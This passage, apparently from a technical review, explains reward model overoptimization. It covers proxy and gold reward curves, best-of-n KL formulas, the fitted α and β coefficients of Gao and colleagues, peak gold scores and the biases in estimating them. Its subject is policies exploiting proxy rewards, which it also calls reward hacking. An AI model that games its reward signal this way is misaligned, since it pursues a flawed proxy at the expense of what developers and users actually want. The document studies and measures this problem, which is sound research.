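# Single-number robustness scores for reward models, computed from proxy and gold overoptimization curves

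## What is an overoptimization curve, and why reduce it to one number?

An overoptimization curve shows how the quality of a language model's responses, measured by a trusted standard, changes as developers optimize the model harder against a reward model. A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs one number, higher for better responses. Developers use reward models because human judgment is slow and expensive, and because nobody has a formula for qualities like helpfulness. Typically the reward model's score climbs throughout optimization, while the trusted score climbs, levels off and then falls. Researchers have proposed several ways to summarize that pattern in a single number that measures how well a reward model holds up under optimization.

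### How a reward model learns from preferences

A reward model begins as an ordinary language model, to which developers add a small output layer that produces a score. They then collect comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label for the response that a person preferred. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets out the standard recipe, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model of pairwise choice. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a judge prefers the response with score r₁ is

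P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the average of −log P over the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction. The zero point of a reward model's scale is therefore arbitrary, and plotting several reward models on one graph requires a convention for setting it.

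Once trained, the reward model can score new responses with little compute, and developers use it to optimize a policy, the language model whose outputs they want to improve. The reward model's score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for what people want.

The problem with optimizing a proxy is known as Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe two ways the law can apply to reward models. In the first, the proxy reward equals true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with the same variance, a response two points above average on the proxy will be, on average, only one point above average in quality, and the other point is noise. Quality then rises more slowly than the proxy reward, but this noise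 alone doesn't make it fall. Gao and colleagues mainly suspect that quality falls because optimization moves the policy away from the kind of responses the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher without limit, even when the extra text no longer helps.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) had already found this effect with human judges. It optimized summarization policies against one reward model to varying degrees, then had labelers compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, the labelers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them.

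The gold score often falls as optimization continues, but not always. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) notes that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant gives every response the wrong value but still ranks them all correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. Wahi also summarizes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, which describes other possible curve shapes, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery.

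### A large reward model in place of people

Drawing such a curve with human judges is expensive because every point needs new labels for the outputs of a differently optimized policy, and neighboring points differ so little that it takes many labels to tell them apart. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, avoided this cost by using a second reward model in place of the human judges, and most later work on these curves builds on their setup.

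In place of human judgment, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project. They called it the gold reward model, and its score is the gold reward. They sampled pairs of responses to the same prompt from a policy and marked whichever had the higher gold reward as preferred, however narrow the margin. This produced 100,000 comparisons. They held back 10% for testing and trained proxy reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They also trained two smaller models, which did barely better than chance, and left them out. They then optimized policies against each proxy and used the gold model only to grade the results.

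The gold model is deliberately larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) explains that this imitates real conditions, where human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully. The gold reward is correct by definition, so the setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really intended, a limitation Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

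The design has changed little since, apart from the size of the models. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion.

### Measuring the curve

The curve plots reward on the vertical axis and the amount of optimization on the horizontal axis. The amount of optimization is usually measured by the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. This is the average of log(p/q) over responses sampled from the optimized policy, where p is a response's probability under the optimized policy and q is its probability under the initial policy. It is zero when the two policies behave identically, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

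OpenAI's blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* shows that if someone keeps sampling from a policy until a response lands in a chosen set, the KL divergence of the result from the original policy is −log p, where p is the probability that a single sample lands in the set. In this special case, 1.84 nats corresponds to restricting the policy to about a sixth of its usual output, and 5.93 nats to about one part in 377.

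The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n: draw n responses from the initial policy and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. Raising n applies more pressure without any training. The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula comes from ranking every possible response by proxy reward and giving it a position u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of n draws has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1 when n is large. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the selected responses. That equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u is −1/n. The formula gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.93 for n = 1024, so multiplying n by 64 adds only about four nats.

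Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence. Earlier work had assumed it was exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, for which the true KL divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the likeliest response. At n = 1024, the error stays below 0.01 nats if no response has a probability above roughly one in 200 million. Long free-form answers usually meet that condition, but one-word answers don't.

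The gold reward at each n also has to be estimated. The obvious method is to draw n responses, record the gold reward of the one with the highest proxy reward, and repeat, but this takes n new responses for every data point. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) found a method that needs far fewer responses in *WebGPT*, a project on question answering with a web browser, and Gao and colleagues adopted it. The method draws one large pool of N responses, sorts them by proxy reward from lowest to highest, and averages the gold reward of the top-ranked response over all subsets of size n. The response in position i ranks highest in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so its gold reward is weighted by that fraction. The estimate is unbiased, and the same pool can be used for every n up to N.

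For example, a prompt might have four responses whose gold rewards, in order of rising proxy reward, are −0.5, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.4. For n = 2, there are six possible pairs. The second response has the higher proxy reward in one pair, the third in two and the fourth in three, so the estimate is (0.1 + 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.4)/6, or 0.517.

| n | KL by the formula (nats) | Estimated gold reward | Gain over n = 1 |
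|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.225 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.517 | 0.292 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.525 | 0.300 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.400 | 0.175 |

This is a small overoptimization curve. The gold reward rises and then drops because the response with the highest proxy reward, which is always chosen at n = 4, has only the second-highest gold reward. A real curve averages such estimates over many prompts. Aouad and colleagues, for instance, drew 8,192 responses for each of 128 test prompts.

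Best-of-n quickly becomes impractical. According to OpenAI's post, reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per prompt, though Gao and colleagues did go that far once to test a prediction. The usual way to apply more optimization is reinforcement learning, for which they used PPO (proximal policy optimization). PPO samples responses from the policy, scores them with the proxy, adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, and repeats, with a limit on how far each update can move the policy. There is no formula for the KL divergence under PPO, so researchers estimate it by sampling from the current policy and averaging the difference between the log-probabilities that the current and initial policies assign to each sample. In these experiments the KL divergence grew steadily over training, so successive checkpoints of one run trace out a curve.

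Gao and colleagues then adjusted the scores so that they could plot the curves on the same graph. They subtracted each reward model's average score on the initial policy's responses, so every curve starts at zero. They scaled the gold scores to unit variance, so a gold reward of 1 means one standard deviation above the initial policy's average. Training on labels that don't reflect the gold model's confidence leaves a proxy's scale badly calibrated, so they rescaled each proxy's scores to fit a validation set of labels that did reflect it. These adjustments don't change which response is selected in best-of-n, because they preserve the order of the scores.

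Finally, they plotted the rewards against d, the square root of the KL divergence, reasoning that KL behaves like a squared distance. On this axis, best-of-16 is at 1.35 and best-of-1024 is at 2.44.

### Why researchers want a single number

A study of a dozen reward models produces a dozen pairs of proxy and gold curves, which are hard to compare by eye. Gold curves can cross. With one reward model, the gold score might rise quickly and peak at 3 nats, while with another it rises slowly and is still rising at 8. Which one looks more robust depends on which part of the plot the reader looks at. The axes can also differ between plots. Gao and colleagues, for example, plotted best-of-n and PPO over different horizontal ranges.

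People choosing between reward models need a single number to rank them by. Accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score, is easy to compute. But *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen et al., 2024) found that reward models with similar accuracy can produce policies of quite different quality, and that accuracy alone may not fully reflect overoptimization. The overoptimization curve directly measures what happens under optimization, so it is a natural source for a better number.

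A single number also makes it possible to track the effect of a training choice. To find out how much additional preference data helps, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on anywhere from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, took the highest gold reward from each proxy's curve, and fitted a formula for how it grows with the amount of data. Computing a correlation across reward models also requires one value per model. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, where they examined how closely reward model benchmarks correlate with the degree of overoptimization.

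Four candidates for the number recur in this literature. The peak gold score is the highest gold reward on the curve, and the peak KL is the KL divergence at which it occurs. The degree of overoptimization, γ, is the area between the fitted proxy and gold curves divided by the area under the gold curve. The coefficients α and β come from a formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to the gold curve, in which α sets the initial rise and β the downward bend.

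## What do the fitted coefficients of the curve measure?

Researchers often compute the other robustness scores from the coefficients α and β, so it makes sense to start with these. Anyone who has both can work out the peak gold score, the peak KL and the area under the gold curve by algebra. Gao and colleagues tried several formulas on the curves of all their reward models and settled on one for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning (RL):

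- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- RL: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold reward relative to the initial policy's average, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the logarithm is natural. Every combination of reward model and optimizer has its own α and β.

### Where the formulas put the peak

The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope is α − 2βd, which starts at α and reaches zero at

d* = α/2β.

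Substituting that value into the formula gives a peak gold score of α²/4β, at a KL divergence of α²/4β². The gold reward returns to zero at d = α/β, where d is twice its value at the peak and the KL divergence is four times as large. Past that point, the optimized policy is worse than the one it started from.

The RL curve has slope α − β − β log d, which reaches zero at

d* = exp(α/β − 1).

At that point α − β log d* equals β, so the peak gold score is βd*. The gold reward returns to zero at 2.72d*, so relative to its peak the RL curve falls more gradually than the parabola.

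Gao and colleagues plot the maximum best-of-n gold score they predicted for each size of reward model, and the caption mistakenly gives the formula for that maximum as α/2β. That formula gives the value of d at which the gold score peaks, and the peak score itself is α²/4β. Doubling every gold score must double the maximum, but it also doubles both α and β, which leaves α/2β unchanged. Anyone who used the caption's formula to rank reward models by peak gold score would actually be ranking them by the KL at which that score peaks.

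### What α and β stand for

In the best-of-n formula, α is the slope of the gold curve at the start, before the bend matters. Gao and colleagues connect it to independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy. When selection raises the average proxy reward by some amount, the gold reward rises by that amount times

V/(V + N),

where V is the variance of the gold reward and N is the variance of the noise. This fraction is the same at every level of optimization, so the noise affects only α. The proxy reward itself grows roughly in proportion to d, so Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between the proxy's slope and α as the amount of optimization that goes into selecting noise. They expect a related problem to look the same on the curve. If longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers run long, then selecting for length raises the proxy reward without improving the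 answers.

Aouad and colleagues proved a result that limits α. They model the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any t > 0, a standard inequality from information theory limits the gain in gold reward to KL/t + tσ²/2. The limit is tightest at t = √(2KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2KL), or about 1.41σd. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier information-theoretic proof that reward can grow no faster than the square root of KL.

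With gold scores scaled to unit variance, α is at most about 1.41 under this model, even for a perfect proxy. If the proxy has noise with the same variance as the gold reward, its standard deviation is 1.41, and the same inequality limits its gain to 2d. Half of that gain is noise, so α is at most 1.

β controls the bend. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to failures outside the reward model's training distribution. They use this reading to work out what happens when developers retrain the reward model as they go. Suppose developers split a run of total length d into k equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), for a total of

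R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold reward, which recovers part of the loss from the β term but doesn't reduce the noise that lowers α. The result can't hold for an unlimited number of stages, because the RL formula is not valid at small d. Gao and colleagues left testing the result's assumptions to later work.

This reading makes β the natural robustness score, with lower values better, because further optimization soon does harm when β is high. When α is low, each unit of optimization achieves less than it could, but further optimization still helps.

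However, α and β measure separate effects only if the noise meets certain assumptions. Gao and colleagues point out that a falling gold curve must come either from failures other than noise or from noise that breaks their assumptions. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines noise that breaks them. It proves that when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no better than the initial policy, because optimization finds the enormous errors instead of good responses. With light-tailed errors, loosening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true quality. Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. This supports attributing β to out-of-distribution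 failure in current reward models, but a high β alone can't establish the cause.

β also loses its meaning on curves of an unusual shape. Wahi lists a decline followed by recovery among the possibilities. The best-of-n formula can fit such a curve, but only with both coefficients negative. A ranking by lowest β would then put a reward model that does immediate harm ahead of one whose gold curve climbs for a long time and bends slightly.

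### How well the formulas fit

The strongest evidence for the best-of-n formula is a prediction that Gao and colleagues made in advance. They chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted gold scores well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Multiplying n by 60 extends the curve by only 30% on the d axis, from 2.43 to 3.16, so the test was less demanding than it may appear. They also fitted the RL formula to the low-KL part of each curve and checked it against the rest, but they had chosen its form after seeing the full curves.

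The RL formula gives the curve an infinite slope at the origin, because −β log d grows without limit as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues say the formula probably fails near the origin, and they tried two replacements with a finite starting slope. The first, d(α − β log(1 + d)), extrapolated substantially worse. The second, d(α − βdᶜ), needs a third coefficient, c, which was small in the best fits. As c shrinks toward zero, this power law turns into the RL formula, because (dᶜ − 1)/c approaches log d. With c = 1, it is the best-of-n formula. The RL and best-of-n formulas therefore belong to one family and differ in how sharply the curve bends.

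Both formulas describe averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave differently. Gao and colleagues used a 12-million-parameter proxy to choose among a policy's answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the chosen answer was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it was a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34, and at n = 30,000, a description of a pothole, which scored 0.55. The proxy reward rose throughout, but no choice of α and β would fit the gold scores.

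Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. A straight line in d looked right but fitted poorly because the best-of-n proxy curve bends slightly. Fitting the gold formulas to the proxy scores gave much lower values of β than for the gold reward and consistently underestimated the proxy reward at higher KL, where it seemed to grow roughly in proportion to d. This problem affects any score that relies on a fitted proxy curve.

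### How the coefficients change with model size and data

To test how reward model size affects the coefficients, Gao and colleagues trained reward models of different sizes on the same 90,000 comparisons and used each to optimize a 1.2-billion-parameter policy. Under best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with reward model size, and β fell as the models grew. They interpreted this as a steady improvement in robustness. The trends were regular enough to predict the peak gold score for each size. However, a logarithmic decline reaches zero at some finite size, so the trend in β must eventually flatten unless overoptimization disappears.

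Under RL, one value of α worked for every reward model and only β changed with size, so β works best as a single score there. Because log 1 = 0, all RL curves with the same α have a gold reward of α at 1 nat. Beyond 1 nat, the curve with the lower β is higher. If the curves peak in that region, the one with the lower β also peaks at a higher KL and a higher gold score, so ranking the reward models by β, peak gold score or peak KL gives the same order. Under best-of-n, where α changes too, the rankings can disagree.

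More training comparisons raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but α and β didn't follow trends as clean as those for model size. A threshold may be part of the reason. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. More data helped only above that threshold, and larger models generally improved faster. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same data four times made no difference. Aouad and colleagues note that this work gave no explicit law for data size, and they modeled how the peak gold score grows with data instead of refitting α and β.

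Gao and colleagues also hypothesized that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, regardless of their size and amount of training data. Their results only weakly supported this.

### Two curves that β and α rank differently

The two coefficients can rank a pair of curves differently. In an invented best-of-n example, curve A has α = 1.0 and β = 0.2, and curve B has α = 0.8 and β = 0.1. A starts more steeply, but B bends less.

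| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward, A | Gold reward, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.44 | 1.25 | 1.36 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 1.53 |

The curves cross where 1.0 − 0.2d equals 0.8 − 0.1d, which is at d = 2, or a KL of 4 nats. Best-of-n sampling reaches that KL at about 147 responses, so a developer who plans to use best-of-16 should choose reward model A, and one who plans to use best-of-1024 should choose B. Ranking by β alone would make B look twice as robust because its curve bends half as much, which is misleading for anyone drawing fewer responses than that threshold. Ranking by α alone would put A first, although B is better above the threshold.

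Curve A peaks at d = 2.5 (6.25 nats) with a gold reward of 1.25, and curve B peaks at d = 4 (16 nats) with a gold reward of 1.60. Reaching A's peak takes about 1,400 responses per prompt, while reaching B's takes about 24 million. Both curves are therefore unturned in an experiment that stops at n = 1,024, meaning gold reward is still rising at the last measurement.

### Why an unturned curve can't separate α from β

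Dividing the best-of-n formula by d gives R/d = α − βd, so a plot of R/d against d is a straight line with intercept α and slope −β. Estimating the slope accurately requires points spread over a wide range of d, and a curve that has not yet turned down may cover only a short range. If the estimated slope is too steep, the line must start higher to pass through the same points, so a fit that overestimates β also overestimates α.

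Suppose a researcher measures curve B only up to best-of-16. A curve with α = 0.85 and β = 0.145 stays within 0.015 of it over the whole range, where the gold reward climbs to 0.90. Measurement error could easily hide a gap that small, but the second curve's β is 45% higher and its peak gold score is 1.25 instead of 1.60. If the measurements extend to best-of-1024, the highest β that keeps a curve about as close to curve B is roughly 0.115, an error of 15%. In general, for a given measurement error, the uncertainty in β is inversely proportional to the largest KL measured. Since KL grows only with the logarithm of n, going from best-of-16 to best-of-1024 takes 64 times as many responses but cuts the uncertainty by a factor of only about three.

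This is a problem for β as a robustness score because the most robust reward models peak latest. Their curves have barely begun to bend when the measurements stop, so the fit determines β least precisely, relative to its size, for the models that should rank highest. This uncertainty also affects the peak KL, which depends on the ratio of α to β.

### Why a best-of-n β and an RL β are different quantities

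The coefficients α and β mean different things in the two formulas. Under best-of-n, R/d falls by β each time d increases by 1, while under RL it falls by β each time d is multiplied by 2.72. In the best-of-n formula α is the starting slope, while in the RL formula it is the gold reward at a KL divergence of 1 nat.

Curve A's coefficients, α = 1.0 and β = 0.2, produce a very different curve in the RL formula. The RL curve peaks at d = e⁴, or 54.6, which is almost 3,000 nats, while the best-of-n curve peaks at 6.25 nats. The predicted peak gold score is 10.9 standard deviations above the initial policy's average under RL, compared with 1.25 under best-of-n. A β of 0.2 that describes a moderately fragile reward model under best-of-n would therefore describe an implausibly robust one under RL.

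The horizontal axes of the best-of-n and RL curves aren't comparable either. Gao and colleagues found that RL uses far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, whereas each RL step starts from the policy produced by the previous step, and without a KL penalty the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. They concluded that KL shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. A smaller problem is that the standard formula for best-of-n overstates the KL when answers are very short, which inflates d and makes both best-of-n coefficients too low.

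### Later fits

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) applied the formulas to methods that train a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with no separate reward model. They tested direct preference optimization (DPO), the best known of these methods, and two relatives, IPO and SLiC. They trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using about 92,000 comparisons and seven settings for how strongly training keeps the policy close to its starting point. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out prompts, and the policy's win rate replaced the gold reward.

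The win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. The RL formula fitted them with half the root-mean-square error of a quadratic in KL, but that quadratic was a weak comparison because neither of Gao and colleagues' formulas has that shape. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, the error was about the same as for the RL formula. The data therefore support using d rather than KL as the horizontal axis, but they don't determine which formula is right. This matters because the two formulas would give different values of β for the same win rates.

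Because the experiment has no separate reward model, β here describes the degradation of a whole training recipe, including the policy's size, the preference data and the training objective. The formula also fixes R at zero when d is zero, although an untrained policy normally wins some comparisons, and it eventually falls below zero, which a win rate can't do.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, moved further from the original meaning. They also trained policies directly on preference pairs, but they redefined d to avoid the extra computation that KL requires. Their d is the average margin by which the policy favors the preferred response, measured as the difference in log-probability per token. They set a target for this margin at six values from 0 to 1 and fitted the RL formula to GPT-4 win rates for policies based on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The win rates again rose and then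 fell, and the paper describes the fit as accurate. But this β has no numerical relation to one computed from KL. The margin can be negative, which leaves log d undefined, and a margin of zero doesn't mean that the policy is unchanged.

Kim and colleagues stayed closer to the original setup. They fitted the best-of-n formula to the gold and proxy curves of 14 publicly available reward models on math problems, with n up to 1,024, although Gao and colleagues had trouble fitting proxy curves. They used the coefficients only to compute the area-based score γ. Computing an area within the measured range is a safer use of the fit than interpreting β itself, because pairs of α and β that trace nearly the same curve also enclose nearly the same area.

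In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the most recent of these studies, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) did not rely on their KL curves. They trained creative-writing policies with reward models that write out a verdict on which of two stories is better. Their analysis software had smoothed some of the KL values before saving them, and some came out negative, which a true KL divergence can't be. Every term in both formulas contains d, so these errors carry over into α and β. The researchers instead averaged each policy's five highest Elo ratings, which they computed from pairwise wins under a gold model, and fitted that average to the sizes of the policy and the reward model. The fit accounted for 95% of the variation across 16 configurations. They present it as a summary of those runs, not as a law for predicting new ones.

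## What does the peak gold score measure, and what does it miss?

The peak gold score is the gold score a developer would get by optimizing against the reward model and stopping when that score is highest. It is 1.25 for curve A and 1.60 for curve B.

The main advantage of the peak gold score is that it is in units of quality. A peak of 1.25 means that optimizing against the reward model can raise the average response 1.25 standard deviations above the initial policy's average, whereas a β of 0.2 is hard to interpret on its own. On a benchmark with checkable answers, the peak is the percentage correct. Its height is also the same whether the curve is plotted against n, KL or training steps, so errors in measuring KL don't affect it.

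### Stopping at the right moment

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the best stopping point the hacking threshold. They studied methods such as best-of-n that draw several responses and select one by proxy reward. Their main theorem is that, as optimization increases, the expected gold reward either always moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. A developer who saw it rise and then start to fall could stop searching, because it would not rise again.

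They state the theorem for any bounded, non-negative gold reward, which is too general. Suppose the gold reward is 1 for the top 0.1% of responses by proxy reward, 0 for the rest of the top 10%, 1 for the rest of the top half, and 0 for the bottom half. The expected gold reward under best-of-n is then

1 − 0.999ⁿ + 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ.

This rises to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to about 0.05 near n = 45, and is back up to 0.63 at n = 1,000. The theorem does hold if gold reward changes direction at most once as proxy reward increases. Many reward models may meet this condition, but when one doesn't, the first peak on its curve needn't be the highest.

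Finding the threshold also requires gold scores, because the proxy reward keeps rising past it. Khalaf and colleagues' tuning algorithm, HedgeTune, therefore needs true rewards as well as proxy rewards. In a research setup, a gold model can supply them, but a developer whose gold standard is human judgment has to pay for labels at several levels of optimization. Without those labels, the peak is an upper limit on the gold score the developer can expect from a single stopping point for all prompts.

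The peak gold score doesn't measure how steeply the gold reward falls after the peak. This matters most when a developer optimizes far past the peak, because the curve is flat at the top and a small overshoot loses little reward. At twice the KL of the peak, the developer still keeps 83% of the peak gold reward under the best-of-n formula and 92% under the RL formula.

The peak gold score also can't be negative, because the curve includes the initial policy, which has a gold reward of zero. A reward model that makes responses worse from the start therefore gets a peak of zero, the same score as one that scores responses at random.

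### How the peak grows with preference data

Gao and colleagues reported the maximum gold score for every combination of reward model size and dataset size they trained. Aouad and colleagues used a simple model to derive a formula for how this maximum grows with data, then tested the formula.

In their model, there is a large universe of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a candidate answer to a new prompt with probability p. The training data consist of M comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the new prompt. A policy then selects a candidate answer, staying within a KL divergence of K from a base policy that has no information about rewards. Its expected gain in gold reward over the base policy is at most

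σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The part with K is the same σ√(2K) limit that caps α. The part with M follows from the number of responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and their labels give no information about other responses, so choosing an unseen response gains nothing on average. Of the responses in the data, on average at most 2pM are candidates for the new prompt. The policy's expected gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z, where Z is the largest gain among those candidates, or zero if they are all below average.

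The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials. For any t > 0, the average of e^(tZ) is therefore at most 1 + 2pM·e^(t²σ²/2), which is in turn at most (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t limits the average of Z to

log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

This is smallest at t = √(2 log(1 + 2pM))/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Aouad and colleagues also proved that this rate of growth is achievable. M comparisons are enough to compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses once, which reveals the set's full ranking. When K and p√M are both large, a policy that uses this ranking gains at least about σ√(2 min(K, log(p√(2M)))). Since log √M is half of log M, the upper and lower limits differ by a factor of at most about √2. Random label errors of the kind the Bradley–Terry model describes don't change the upper limit or the growth rate of the lower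 one.

At the peak, the developer can choose K, so the amount of data sets the limit, and the peak should grow very slowly, like √log M. If pM is 1,000, the limit is 3.90σ, and ten times as much data raises it only to 4.45σ.

The gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off, giving 300 comparisons per prompt. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 by changing the number of prompts. They ran best-of-n on the 128 test prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold gain. In each setting they fitted a + b·f(M) to the peaks of ten proxies, trying four choices of f.

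For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak (R²), compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The data rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely separate √log M from log M, because over this range of M a straight line in log M can match √log M to within about 2% of the total rise in √log M.

When the researchers replaced the labels with noisy ones, 33.6% of which differed from the originals, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √log M did, with an R² of 0.954 against 0.951. The evidence for √log M comes from the two larger proxies. With noiseless labels, it predicted their peaks significantly better than log M did, though its R² for the largest proxy was only 0.972. The results were much the same when the researchers replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, which reweights the whole pool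 of responses toward those with high proxy rewards and approximates RL with a KL penalty.

The choice between the two forms matters for anyone planning to buy more data. If both fit the existing range equally well, then under √log M another hundredfold increase in comparisons would add about 59% of the rise already seen, and under log M it would add about 74%.

The fits test the shape of the growth but not the theorem's constant, because a and b were free parameters. The model also simplifies by treating every response's gold reward as independent, whereas a real reward model learns from one response about similar ones. The gold rewards were not exactly normal either, since all the distributions had a longer tail on the low side for the four prompts the researchers examined.

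Another limitation is that best-of-8192 reaches only 8 nats. A curve still rising at that point would enter the fit at its last measured value, below its true peak. For curve B, stopping at best-of-1024 would give 1.36 instead of 1.60. Since the theory implies that more data supports more optimization, this error would mostly affect the proxies with the most data and make growth with data look slower than it is.

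Even so, the peak gold score followed a much cleaner trend with the amount of data than α and β did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which is a practical reason to use it to track the effect of a training choice.

### Why the highest measured point is too high

Each point on a measured curve has some error, and the highest point is more likely than the others to have been raised by its error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name in decision analysis and showed that a chosen option's value should be expected to fall short of its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) proved that the highest of several unbiased estimates is too high on average unless the best option, or every option tied for best, is certain to have the highest estimate.

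Suppose a reward model's gold curve has a flat top, where the true gold reward is 1.20 at every checkpoint. Each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of three measurements on the flat top averages 1.24, and the highest of ten averages 1.28, so measuring more checkpoints raises the peak gold score without any change in the reward model. A second reward model might have a sharp peak of 1.22 and much lower values on either side. Its measured peak would average about 1.22, so the first model, measured at ten checkpoints on its flat top, would usually rank higher even though its true peak is lower.

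The bias is worst when the errors are independent and the true values are equal. Van Hasselt cites a general limit on the bias that holds for any error distribution. For ten such points, the limit is three times the standard deviation of the error, or 0.15 here. The bias is usually much smaller for best-of-n curves, because the estimates for neighboring values of n come from the same pool of responses, so their errors largely move together and don't favor one n over another. Each checkpoint from an RL run needs fresh responses, so chance errors are more likely to favor one checkpoint over another.

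One remedy is to choose n on one set of prompts and measure the gold reward at that n on another, then swap the sets and average the two results. Van Hasselt proved that this kind of estimate is never too high on average, but it is too low whenever noise can lead to the wrong choice. In his example, a classifier has a true error rate of 50%. The best-looking settings gave an estimate of 41.7%, which is too optimistic, while selecting and scoring on separate data gave 54.2%, which is too pessimistic. No method is unbiased in general, and the underestimate can even be larger than the overestimate it replaces.

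The lower estimate may be more useful to a developer, though, because it approximates the gold reward they would get by choosing n with a limited number of gold scores.

The other remedy is to fit a formula to the whole curve and report the fitted peak. Every measurement then contributes, so one that is high by chance has little effect. But the result depends on the formula being right. If the gold score hasn't started to fall within the measured range, the fitted peak is also an extrapolation, and small measurement errors can change it a lot. A compromise is to report the highest point of the fitted curve within the measured range.

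### What happens after the peak

Two training runs can reach the same peak gold score but finish with very different gold scores. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives clear examples, although its proxy is a prompted language model rather than a trained reward model. The proxy, GPT-4o mini, checks each response against a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it marks as met. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, provided the gold score by grading responses to separate test prompts every 20 training steps.

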